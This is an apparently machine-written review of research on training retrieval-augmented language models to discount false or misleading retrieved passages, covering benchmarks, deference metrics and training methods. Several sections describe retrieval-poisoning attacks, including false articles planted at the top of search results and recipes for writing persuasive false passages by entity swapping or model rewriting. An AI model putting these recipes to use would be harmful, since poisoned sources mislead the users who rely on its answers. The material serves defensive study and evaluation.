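# Training language models to discount unreliable retrieved sources without being given trust scores

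## What a reader model is asked to learn

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Developers use it because a model's own knowledge ends where its training data ends, and is good on famous subjects but poor on obscure ones. The fetched documents can supply what the model lacks, but they also bring in any mistakes, jokes and lies they contain. In May 2024, one search engine gave users answers that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) points out that both answers accurately reflected retrieved pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Since then, researchers have tried to train the answering model itself to discount such pages using only the retrieved text and what it already knows, with no outside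 service to rate the sources.

### From question to answer

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, write the process as two formulas. An encoder $E$ turns the question $q$ and every document $D_i$ in a collection $\mathcal{D}$ into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A similarity function $\sigma$ compares the question's vector with each document's, and the retriever $R$ returns the $k$ documents that score highest:

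$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}\big)$$

A language model $F$ then receives the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction $P$, and writes the answer $y$:

$$y = F(q,\, R(q,\mathcal{D}),\, P)$$

$F$ is the reader model. The first formula has no term for whether a passage is true. The retriever measures how related a passage is to the question, so a false passage that repeats the question's wording can easily outscore a true one.

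Suppose the question is "Who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" The answer is Wilhelm Röntgen, in 1901. The retriever returns five passages:

1. an encyclopaedia entry on Röntgen that mentions the 1901 prize;
2. a newspaper's history of the Nobel Prizes, with Röntgen as the first physics laureate;
3. a page on the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went to Jacobus van 't Hoff;
4. a blog post with the claim that Albert Einstein won the first physics prize;
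5. a forum post that paraphrases the blog.

The Einstein claim comes from *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which gives it as a sample of the misinformation generated for its experiments. Passage 3 is a distractor, which looks relevant but does not answer the question. Passage 4 is a counterfactual passage, which is relevant but false. Passage 5 is an echo, and it adds no independent support because its author's only source was the blog. Passages 1 and 2 corroborate each other if neither writer copied the other.

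The reader also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between passages, or between a passage and this knowledge. The Nobel example may contain both kinds. Pham Van and Tran cite an estimate that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other.

### Three grounds for doubting a passage

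A reader could reject the blog post because it remembers Röntgen. To find out whether a model has such a memory, researchers ask the question with no passages attached. *FIDES* (2026), a paper on conflicts between retrieval and memory, excludes from its test set every question the model fails in this closed-book form, because a passage can't conflict with an answer the model doesn't remember. Memory is a weak guide beyond the questions that pass this filter. On GRACE, a benchmark Pham Van and Tran built from questions about the public database Wikidata, the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, answered 43.4% of the questions correctly from memory and 44.6% wrongly.

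The other passages also provide evidence. Two of the five name Röntgen and two name Einstein, so a simple count gives a tie. The reader model can break the tie only if it detects that the forum post is a copy of the blog and gives the post little or no separate weight.

A reader model can also use the passage's content and stated origin. If a blog post dates a prize to 1901 but says it was awarded for a 1905 paper, the text contradicts itself, and the model needs no outside knowledge to detect the error. Origin is indicated by labels such as a newspaper's name or a forum handle. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolates the effect of these labels with 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and products, attributed to fictional sources. It measures how much the probability of an answer changes when a source name appears above its table. The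 models could not rely on memorized facts, and both versions were equally plausible. Across 13 openly available models, the overall ranking placed government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private persons and social media users.

In the same experiments, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned models to reduce this effect, which cut the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. A reader model's repetition bias and its source preferences are therefore at least partly separate, and training can change the first while leaving most of the second in place.

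Each of three hypothetical readers was trained on data that taught it only one rule for choosing an answer. The memory reader saw only questions it could already answer, and learned to stick to its own answer. The counting reader saw false claims only in a minority of passages, and learned to follow the majority. The origin reader saw false claims only on blogs and forums, and learned to prefer other sources. The table gives the answer each rule produces.

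| Test case | Memory reader | Counting reader | Origin reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel question, passages 1 to 4 | Röntgen | Röntgen | Röntgen |
| Nobel question, all five passages | Röntgen | Tie | Röntgen |
| Passages 1 to 4, with the false claim under an encyclopaedia's name and the true ones on blogs | Röntgen | Röntgen | Einstein |
| A question on village history that the model never learned, with two accurate newspaper reports and one false blog post | A guess | Correct | Correct |

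If every test case is like the one in the top row, all three readers get full marks. A higher score when false passages are present therefore does not by itself show that a reader has learned to judge sources. If the test questions have also passed a closed-book filter like the one in *FIDES*, a reader that ignores every passage would do very well. To tell the skills apart, a test needs cases where the grounds disagree or where only one of them is present.

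### Systems that receive a credibility score

Earlier work avoided the problem by handing the reader a verdict along with each passage. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, called their version Credibility-aware Generation. Every document carries a label of high, medium or low. In their benchmark the label starts from the document's relevance to the question, $R$ (here a level from 1 to 3), drops with its age $T$, and can never exceed the reliability $S$ of its source:

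$$\mathrm{Cred} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/\text{threshold} \rfloor,\ 1),\ S\big)$$

Without fine-tuning, models made little use of the reliability labels, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,000 labelled examples, with explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing the correct answers. On news questions mixed with fake articles, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.204 with plain retrieval and 0.315 with labels in its prompt, while their fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.613. The fake articles carried a low reliability label because the experimenters had commissioned them as fakes, so the model learned to use reliability judgments that people had already made.

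Deng and colleagues' method, CrAM, requires no training. It finds the attention heads (the components that set how much each word draws on the others) that contribute most to a wrong answer when a false document is present, then scales down the attention those heads give each document according to its score. With Llama3-8B on trivia questions, adding one false document to four good ones cut exact-match accuracy from 64.3% to 36.8%, and CrAM brought it back to 64.4%. Those figures assume ideal scores, 10 for every good document and 1 for every false one. When GPT-3.5 produced the scores instead, CrAM still beat the alternatives that did not use fine-tuning. CrAM rescales the scores as $(s_i - \min)/(\max - \min)$, so the lowest-scoring document always gets a weight of zero in the chosen heads, even if its score is 9 and the rest have 10.

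Reliable trust scores are hard to get on the open web. A page published this morning has no track record, and neither do most personal sites. Ratings usually apply to a whole publisher, but accuracy varies from claim to claim. A good newspaper prints errors, and the forum that hosted the glue joke also hosts sound cooking advice. A rating can also become outdated when a site changes hands. If a language model produces the score by reading the page, as GPT-3.5 did for CrAM, that model faces the same problem of judging reliability from the text. A small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026) found little benefit from having a model assess sources this way. When gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

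In their survey, Tran and colleagues class training the reader without scores as a "passive" defence. Such defences are designed on the assumption that bad text has already got past the retriever and any filters, and they aim to limit the damage while the model writes.

### Two errors to balance

A reader model can err by accepting a false passage or rejecting a true one. Reducing either error alone is easy, since a model that ignores every passage never accepts a false one. Balancing the two is hard because the right balance depends on how often the passages are correct.

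Pham Van and Tran make this precise. Give a reader +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstention, that is, for declining to answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so answering pays only when $p$ exceeds one half. Now let $\pi$ be the share of questions on which the passages give the right answer. Any reader that follows a fixed rule has the expected score

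$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when the passages are right and $S(0)$ its score when they are wrong. This is a straight line in $\pi$. A decision-maker who knew $\pi$ could switch rules as it changed, and would do at least as well as every such line at every point.

On GRACE, with scores multiplied by 100, methods that follow the passages or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. With round figures of 70 and −65, a reader model using such a method would average zero when about 48% of contexts are right and 56.5 when 90% are. Two methods that rely on memory first avoided the heavy losses but scored only 40 and 1 on right contexts. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) likewise criticizes current methods for leaning towards either context or memory.

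A large disagreement between a model's memory and the retrieved passages shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. AdaCAD, a method that pushes the answer towards the passages in proportion to how much they change the model's predictions, does worst when the passages are false. Pham Van and Tran tested it on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer from memory but for which it received false context. The model answered 19.9% of them wrongly without AdaCAD and 69.7% with it. Most of the added errors were on questions where the model had abstained without AdaCAD.

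Their own remedy leaves the language model unchanged and lets the operator set $\pi$. Training the reader provides no such setting, though the proportion of false passages in the training set implicitly has a similar effect. A model trained on too many may reject correct evidence because its existing knowledge did not already support it. Training on too few leaves in place the model's original tendency to accept false passages, which is strong: even when allowed to use its own knowledge, Qwen answered correctly on only 8.2% of the false contexts for questions it could answer unaided.

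Developers' published accounts of how their models should behave discuss unreliable sources briefly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, asks for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites" but gives no procedure for recognising such sites. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks for evidence from reliable sources and prefers giving no answer to giving a wrong one. Its rule on untrusted data covers instructions hidden in a page, not the truth of the page's claims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision of the Spec that, among other things, clarified how models should handle false premises.

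### How training changes the reader

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. For the Nobel question the input is the question with its five passages and the target is "Wilhelm Röntgen". The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target, given the input and the tokens before it, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

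$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid q,\ \text{passages},\ y_{<i})$$

Pan and colleagues used this loss with credibility labels in the input, and the methods that do without scores leave the labels out. The loss depends only on the target, so a model that already remembers Röntgen can reach a low loss by learning to ignore the passages. A recent variant, TRACE, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), also lowers the probability of the incorrect candidate, here "Einstein", and is meant to train a reader that falls back on memory when the evidence is unreliable.

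GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It needs no model answer to imitate, only a way to score attempts. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the method compares each reward with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

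Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while keeping each update small. Suppose the reader writes eight answers to the Nobel question, two with Röntgen (reward 1) and six with Einstein (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight had received the same reward, every difference from the mean would have been zero and the reader would have learned nothing from the question. Trainers therefore need questions on which the false passages mislead the reader only some of the time. The reward can also cover the reasoning written before the answer. When it covers only the final answer, Röntgen gets the same reward whether the reader recalled the name from memory or reached it by noticing that the forum post copied the blog.

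## Measuring how the reader treats doubtful sources before training

Researchers need to know how a model behaved before training to credit the training method with an improvement. They usually ask the untrained reader the same questions under four conditions, keeping the rest of the prompt the same: no passages, accurate passages, misleading passages, and a mixture. For the Nobel question, these would be an empty context, the encyclopaedia entry with the newspaper history, the blog post alone, and all three together. The researchers then compare the answers question by question, because a reader that gains ten correct answers from good passages and loses ten others to bad ones has the same average score as it had without passages.

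### Taking the baseline

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions on matters such as a state's minimum wage on a given date, each with "Insufficient information" as one of five options. For each question they made an accurate passage and a false one, identical except for the answer. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and picked out the questions each model answered correctly without passages (388 to 512 per model). On those questions, the models gave the false answer 75.4% of the time when shown only the false passage. Adding the accurate passage cut this to 21.0% on average, but the rate was 3.9% when the accurate passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. A baseline that uses only one order could therefore make the same model look either resistant to false passages or easily misled by them.

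The experiment also used distractors, which were true statements about another year, place or person that pointed to the same wrong answer. Distractors misled the models on 29.3% of the questions when shown alone, but on only 0.9% when shown next to the accurate passage.

These percentages measure deference, the share of previously correct answers that switch to the false answer. If $C$ is the set of questions the reader gets right in a reference condition, and $D$ the set on which it gives the planted answer once the misleading passage is present, then

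$$\text{deference} = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C|}$$

The rate's meaning depends on the reference condition. Wang and colleagues used the model's answers without passages as the reference, so their rate measures how often a passage displaces something the model remembers. Other researchers use its answers with accurate documents, which measures how often a false document displaces an answer the model could work out from evidence.

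The accurate-passage condition is needed even when the model's answers from memory are the reference. In a small test reported in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions correctly from memory. It got 42 of those 74 wrong when given three false passages, and 28 of them wrong when given three Wikipedia passages that were meant to be accurate. An automatic search picked the Wikipedia passages, so some may have been irrelevant. Either way, the false passages account for a net increase of only 14 errors, and a study without the accurate condition would have attributed all 42 to them.

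Lucky guesses are another source of error. A model choosing among five options will sometimes pick the right one without knowing the answer, and it then has little knowledge to weigh against a false passage. On 200 of their questions, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and kept only those each model answered correctly in all three arrangements. About 62% of the supposedly known answers remained, and deference to the false passage fell from 71.1% to 55.3%.

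Abstentions need to be counted separately. When Wang and colleagues told the models to answer only from applicable passages and otherwise abstain, the distractor's success rate fell by about half, from 29.3% to 15.1%. Correct answers fell much further, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now mostly declined to answer. The instruction did ask for abstention, but the rate of misled answers alone would have made the change look like better judgement.

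### Knowing more does not mean resisting more

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested whether a model with better memory is harder to mislead. They used 700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. A language model turned each question into a short reference article that stated the answer, then wrote twelve altered versions, with four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. A search filter controlled which versions a reader could retrieve. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two kinds of damage that assert a wrong answer, averaged over severity.

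| Model | No passages | Accurate passages | Wrong answer substituted | Contradiction inserted | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

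The five models score almost the same when the passages are accurate. When the passages contain a substituted wrong answer, Qwen3-32B's score drops to 29.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's to 74.7%, even though Qwen scored higher when answering from memory. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a closed-book score can't replace a robustness test.

A reader that ignored every passage and answered from memory would have scored 78.6%, slightly more than Opus did, so the Opus figure does not show good judgement of sources. The mixed condition is better evidence that Opus used the passages selectively, since its score of 95.0% is well above what it could achieve from memory. Altered versions made up about 79% of the retrieved text in that condition, but the task was easier than this suggests because half of the twelve versions had only damaged numbers or added filler and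 did not assert a wrong answer.

The filler condition has a related problem. Yang and colleagues found that filler lowered the models' scores by at most five points, and suggest that off-topic text is easier to discard than fluent misinformation. But Llama, which answers 42.3% of the questions correctly from memory, scored over 96% when given only the lightly or moderately padded passages. Most of those passages almost certainly still revealed the answer.

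### Readers that search for themselves

In all of these tests, the reader gets a fixed set of passages. An agent, a model that runs its own searches and decides when to stop, can in principle do better by looking for more evidence. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using four miniature internets. A language model wrote 15,476 articles for 77 invented websites about invented laws, companies and studies. The researchers discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, so memory was of almost no use on the 587 that remained.

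In the adversarial condition, one false article appeared at the top of the first page of search results, and everything else stayed the same. One question was about the maximum fine under a fictional Agent Accountability Act. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gave $8.7 million, cited a review that did not exist, and dismissed the correct figure as a widespread error based on an early draft. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 gave the same answer after reading five or six articles, including accurate ones.

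With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy across all the questions fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Its calls to search and reading tools rose only from 6.45 to 6.61 per question, so it did hardly any extra checking in response to the conflict. The prompt had told every model that some sources were unreliable and that it should compare several.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, which shows that the questions could be answered from the available articles. The scores are weaker evidence of how far people outperform models, because the sample was 50 questions from one of the four worlds. Each question also appeared in both conditions, so anyone who saw it first without the false article may have remembered the answer.

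Newer models have done no better on a similar test, *DRNoise* (2026). Its 100 tasks use records such as ledgers, delivery logs and staff rosters. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No accurate document states the answer, so an agent has to combine certificates with delivery records. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components. The misleading condition adds a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication instead. Deference here is measured against the condition with only the accurate documents.

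| Test | Model | Accuracy without the false document (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Deference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Web | GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | – |
| Synthetic Web | o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | – |
| Synthetic Web | o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | – |
| Synthetic Web | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | – |
| DRNoise | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DRNoise | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| DRNoise | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
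| DRNoise | GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

Further runs with GPT-5.4 help to locate the failure. The model retrieved at least one accurate record in all 100 tasks, but once the false document was in the collection, it stopped after finding a direct answer, and its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. When the experimenters replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, the model solved 63 of the 100 tasks with the false document present, up from 12 in the single run used for these comparisons. When they gave the model all the records at once, with no searching, it solved 91 tasks and deferred on 8.

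Most of this collapse comes from incomplete searching, and a strong model reads conflicting records quite well when it has them all. Training the reader therefore calls for two baselines, one with fixed passages and one with live search. Otherwise, a change in how long the agent searches may be mistaken for a change in how well it reads. Prompting alone can change how long the agent searches. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28, and an instruction that also distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67. The score of 67 is a generous estimate of what prompting can do, because whoever wrote that instruction knew what the attack looked like.

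Planted documents can also mislead agents that write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two open agent systems, each run with three different models, and counted how often the final report endorsed a false conclusion. The average rate was zero without a planted document and 54.7% with one. Planting two to five documents raised it only to about 60%. Timing had a much larger effect, with a rate of 85.5% when the document was introduced just before the agent wrote its report and 40.5% when it was introduced at the start, while later research could still displace it.

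The researchers planted a document only if five models with search access had all classified it as misleading. Those five included the three models that ran the agents, so the same model could identify a document as misleading when that was its only task, but adopt the document's conclusion when writing a report.

### Which cues an untrained model follows

The next step is to find out what in a passage makes an untrained model believe it. An early study of this, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) by Wan and colleagues, looked at relevance and style but not at who had published the text. Schuster and colleagues took up the question of origin with their paired tables. When tables $T_A$ and $T_B$ are attributed to sources $x$ and $y$, the change in probability that they measure is

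$$SP = P(A \mid T_A^{x},\, T_B^{y}) - P(A \mid T_A,\, T_B)$$

Suppose a model chooses table A over table B with probability 0.55 when the tables are unlabelled, perhaps because A comes first. If the probability rises to 0.70 when A is labelled with a government agency's name and B with a social media handle, the preference for the agency is 0.15. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any bias unrelated to the source. Schuster and colleagues also present every pair in both orders and average over all the pairs.

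The ranking of government agencies and newspapers above individuals held in 11 of the 13 models. All 13 preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects. The ranking also held when the models could reply that the question can't be answered, though most of them hardly used that option. On unlabelled pairs, where nothing in the text favoured either answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave it an average probability of 1.5% and Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4%.

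Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably show which source it will favour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two source types was more credible, such as a newspaper or a named person, and compared their answers with their choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons (15 pairs of source types for each of 13 models), the stated preference ran in the same direction as the choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, it ran in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured claims from younger people when choosing between tables but rated older people as more credible when asked.

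In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found the same gap using track records instead of labels. In their scenarios, two sources disagree, and the text states that one has previously been right 7 times out of 8 and the other 4 times out of 8. They ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate request, which of the two claims the evidence supports. They then swap the records and measure how many percentage points the second answer shifts.

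| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Shift in the choice when records are exchanged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

All six models could tell which source had the better record, but their use of that information ranged from none to complete. GPT-5.4 relied instead on whether reports came from separate observations or a single one, a difference that shifted its responses by 70.2 points. Qwen3.5-27B barely responded to track records by default, with a shift of 1.0 point. The shift rose to 25.6 points when the prompt restated the facts about each source just before the question, and to 64.4 when it set out the same facts as a structured record and added a general rule for weighing evidence. This is encouraging for training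 because the model could use the cue but did not do so by default, and fine-tuning might plausibly change that. However, few retrieved pages come with a published accuracy record, so a reader will usually have to infer reliability from weaker signs.

One of those signs is the name of a well-known publisher. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models screenshots of the same news articles under different mastheads and asked whether each came from a credible source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" over "no" was about 99.8% under *The New York Times* and about 1% under the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets largely agreed with professional ratings, but it overrated the *Daily Mail*. In a further test, the masthead had about 1.8 times as much effect as whether the article itself was well sourced. Some of this is due to the question's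 wording, which asked about the source and not the article's claims.

The format of a document also affects how persuasive it is. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a false conclusion entered 61.0% of reports when presented as a research paper, compared with 53.0% for a blog article, 44.0% for a news story and 37.5% for a social media post. Changing the document's institution from high-authority to low-authority had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Authority mattered much more to the results for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system they tested separately, where the rate fell from 54% to 8%.

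In *DRNoise*, a low-status format lowered GPT-5.4's deference to false claims, but a high-status format did not raise it. Deference was 84.0% when the claim came from a trade review, 82.7% when it came from an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the lower figure may reflect its tone as well as its origin. GPT-5.4 still adopted the anonymous post's claim more than half the time, so it has learned only a weak form of the origin rule.

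### When the passages cannot settle the question

Some of these failures are failures to use evidence that was there. In the Synthetic Web, the true fine appeared in several independent articles and the false one in a single article. Other conflicts have no such difference to find. Write $x$ for everything the reader has retrieved, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two candidate answers. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them as

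$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The last fraction represents what the reader believed from memory before reading. The fraction before it represents the text's contribution, which is how much more likely these passages would be if $a$ were true than if $b$ were.

Suppose a model is asked what year a village mill closed, a question it has never seen. A newspaper report gives 1911 and a blog post gives 1913. Assume that newspapers get such dates wrong one time in ten and blogs three times in ten, that their errors are independent, and that a mistaken writer is equally likely to give either year. If 1911 is right, the newspaper was correct and the blog wrong, and the probability of this is proportional to $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. If 1913 is right, the probability is proportional to $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. If both years were equally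 likely before reading the sources, the odds are 27 to 7 in favour of 1911, a probability of about 79%.

Suppose both reports come from newspapers of the same standing and use the same words apart from the year. Each possibility has a probability proportional to $0.9 \times 0.1$, and the wording favors neither (it contributes a factor of exactly 1), so the reader should give each year a 50% chance. No training method can improve on that, because the input lacks the information needed to choose between the years. The reader can do better only by retrieving something else. Under the scoring rule of Pham Van and Tran, a guess at even odds has an expected score of zero, the same as abstention.

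The accurate and false passages in *MisleadQA* are matched in this way, differing only in the answer. Given both passages, the models still chose the correct answer 77.1% of the time. The text cannot explain this result, but the models had already answered these questions correctly from memory. Fine-tuning on pairs like these could raise the score further, though it would do so by teaching the reader to rely on its memory.

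Matched pairs are still useful for checking a test. If the questions are unfamiliar and the order is random, no reader should average much above 50% on them. If a trained reader does, it has probably picked up on a difference the researchers did not intend, such as wording typical of the model that wrote the false passages.

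## Writing false and misleading passages for the training set

To train a reader model to reject false passages, researchers need thousands of examples in which they know exactly what is false. Falsehoods from the web would be the most realistic, but someone would have to check each one. Most researchers instead start from a public question set with known answers, such as Natural Questions or TriviaQA, retrieve real passages for each question, and replace or alter some of them.

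### Five kinds of bad passage

The simplest bad passage is a random one. For *RbFT* (robust fine-tuning), Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) drew random passages from all of Wikipedia. In one example, a question about two airports comes with passages on a baseball pitcher and on farming in Paraguay, which a reader can reject by topic alone.

Tu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages for each question and sampled distractors from those ranked below 50th. A few of these may still contain the answer, because rank is only a rough guide to relevance.

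Before any training, the same researchers measured how much each kind of passage lowers the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered 43.8% of questions correctly with five unaltered passages and 26.5% with no passages. The table gives its accuracy in per cent after they replaced some or all of the five passages.

| Share replaced | Random passages | Low-ranked passages | Passages rewritten around a false answer |
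|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on average | 38.3 | 38.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 7.1 | 16.9 | 9.0 |

False passages do the most damage when some good passages remain. But the model does worse with five random passages than with none, probably in part because the prompt told it to answer from the documents. Random passages are therefore still useful in training, since they can teach a reader model to keep an answer it already knows when the search results are useless.

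The third method, entity swapping, produces a passage that states something false. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) automated this with a program that recognises names, dates and numbers. The program collected 76,953 of them from Wikipedia paragraphs and sorted them into eight types. For each question, it found the answer in the passage, picked a random replacement of the same type and roughly similar length, and substituted it wherever the answer appeared. The run took about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer and produced 99,094 altered items from 174,640 questions. Most of the questions that failed had answers that were not names, dates or numbers.

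Swapping names without regard to context can make a passage inconsistent. In one item, the program replaced Chicago with Amritsar, so the passage describes an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) found mismatches between the new name and the surrounding text in 27.5% of a sample of swapped passages. One passage changed the founder of Victoria's Secret from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham but still called his wife Gaye Raymond. A swap occasionally produces a true statement, as when "Mark Twain" replaces "Samuel Clemens", his real name.

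A language model can avoid these mismatches by rewriting the passage around the false answer. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts the model to change only the answer and any words that grammatically depend on it. Hong and colleagues let the model replace names, negate sentences or rewrite the whole document, provided the result stayed relevant and about as long as the original. They found no mismatches in a sample of these passages, which were also more persuasive than passages made by swapping entities. When 35% of the retrieved passages were altered, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 22.7% with entity swaps and to 16.0% with GPT-4's rewrites.

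The last method is to write a false passage from scratch. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) took real extracts from legal documents, scientific papers, news articles and technical reports, and had GPT-4o write a fictitious counterpart to each, with its own file name. *NOVA* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for five passages per question, each supporting a different false answer. These passages do not corroborate each other, so they pose a different problem from five passages that agree on one false answer.

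A model told to write misinformation does not always produce any. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write misleading stories about recent events, and kept the 8,201 that GPT-4o-mini judged credible and shareable. Two annotators checked 150 of these and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. The filter selected for plausibility, which favors accurate stories. Training a reader model to reject the stories would mostly have taught it to reject true ones.

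Contradictions between documents are even harder to write. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, built a test set that includes conflicts spread over three documents. In one example, the first document states that a family always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, the second that the family goes skiing every winter, and the third that it takes only one holiday a year. Two annotators identified a conflict in only 17 of 40 such items. Gokul and colleagues infer that the contradictions are subtle, but many items may also contain no contradiction. In another example, two identical documents describe a passionate artist and the third describes him as devoted to a single pursuit, which is consistent with the other two.

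### RbFT's procedure and a worked example

Tu and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA and set aside a tenth of them for validation. They kept the top five search results for each question as its original passages, then used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both steps of making false versions.

1. The model receives the question, the correct answer and the original passages, and writes a misleading wrong answer of the same type, such as a person for a person or a date for a date. If the correct answer is not an entity, the model replaces a key entity from the question and uses the replacement as the wrong answer.
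2. The model receives one original passage at a time and rewrites it, replacing everything related to the correct answer with the wrong one. The result has to be fluent, concise and close to the original in style.

A program then replaces each of the five original passages with probability $\tau$. Depending on the version of the training set, the replacements are random passages, distractors, false rewrites or a mixture of the three. The example below is adapted from an illustration in the paper, with four passages instead of five. The question is which album features Pink Floyd's song "Time".

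| Passage | Origin | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An article on *The Dark Side of the Moon* that lists "Time" among its tracks | Original search result | Helpful |
| 2. A general article on Pink Floyd | Low-ranked search result | Possibly relevant but unhelpful |
| 3. An article on the band Nirvana | Random passage | Irrelevant |
| 4. An article that places "Time" on *Wish You Were Here* | Two-step rewrite | Incorrect |

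This material trains the reader to assess every passage, with the list of four labels as the target output, and to answer the question, with "The Dark Side of the Moon" as the target. Tu and colleagues trained readers on both tasks together, and these readers gave more correct answers than untrained ones at every level of replacement.

### Choosing the target output

The correct answer is the easiest target to obtain because the question set already supplies it. The example shows its weakness. Passages 1 and 4 disagree, and neither of the other two helps decide between them, so training on this item rewards the model for either remembering the album or noticing something odd about how passage 4 is written.

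Labelling each passage gives the reader more to learn from, because training can then correct its assessment of a passage even when its answer is right. Hong and colleagues used a simpler version, in which a small classifier attached to the reader learns to mark each passage as altered or unaltered. But labels can be wrong. Tu and colleagues count every original search result as helpful, although they note that top results are rarely flawless. They also count every rewritten passage as incorrect, which is wrong whenever the original did not mention the answer, leaving the rewriting model nothing to change.

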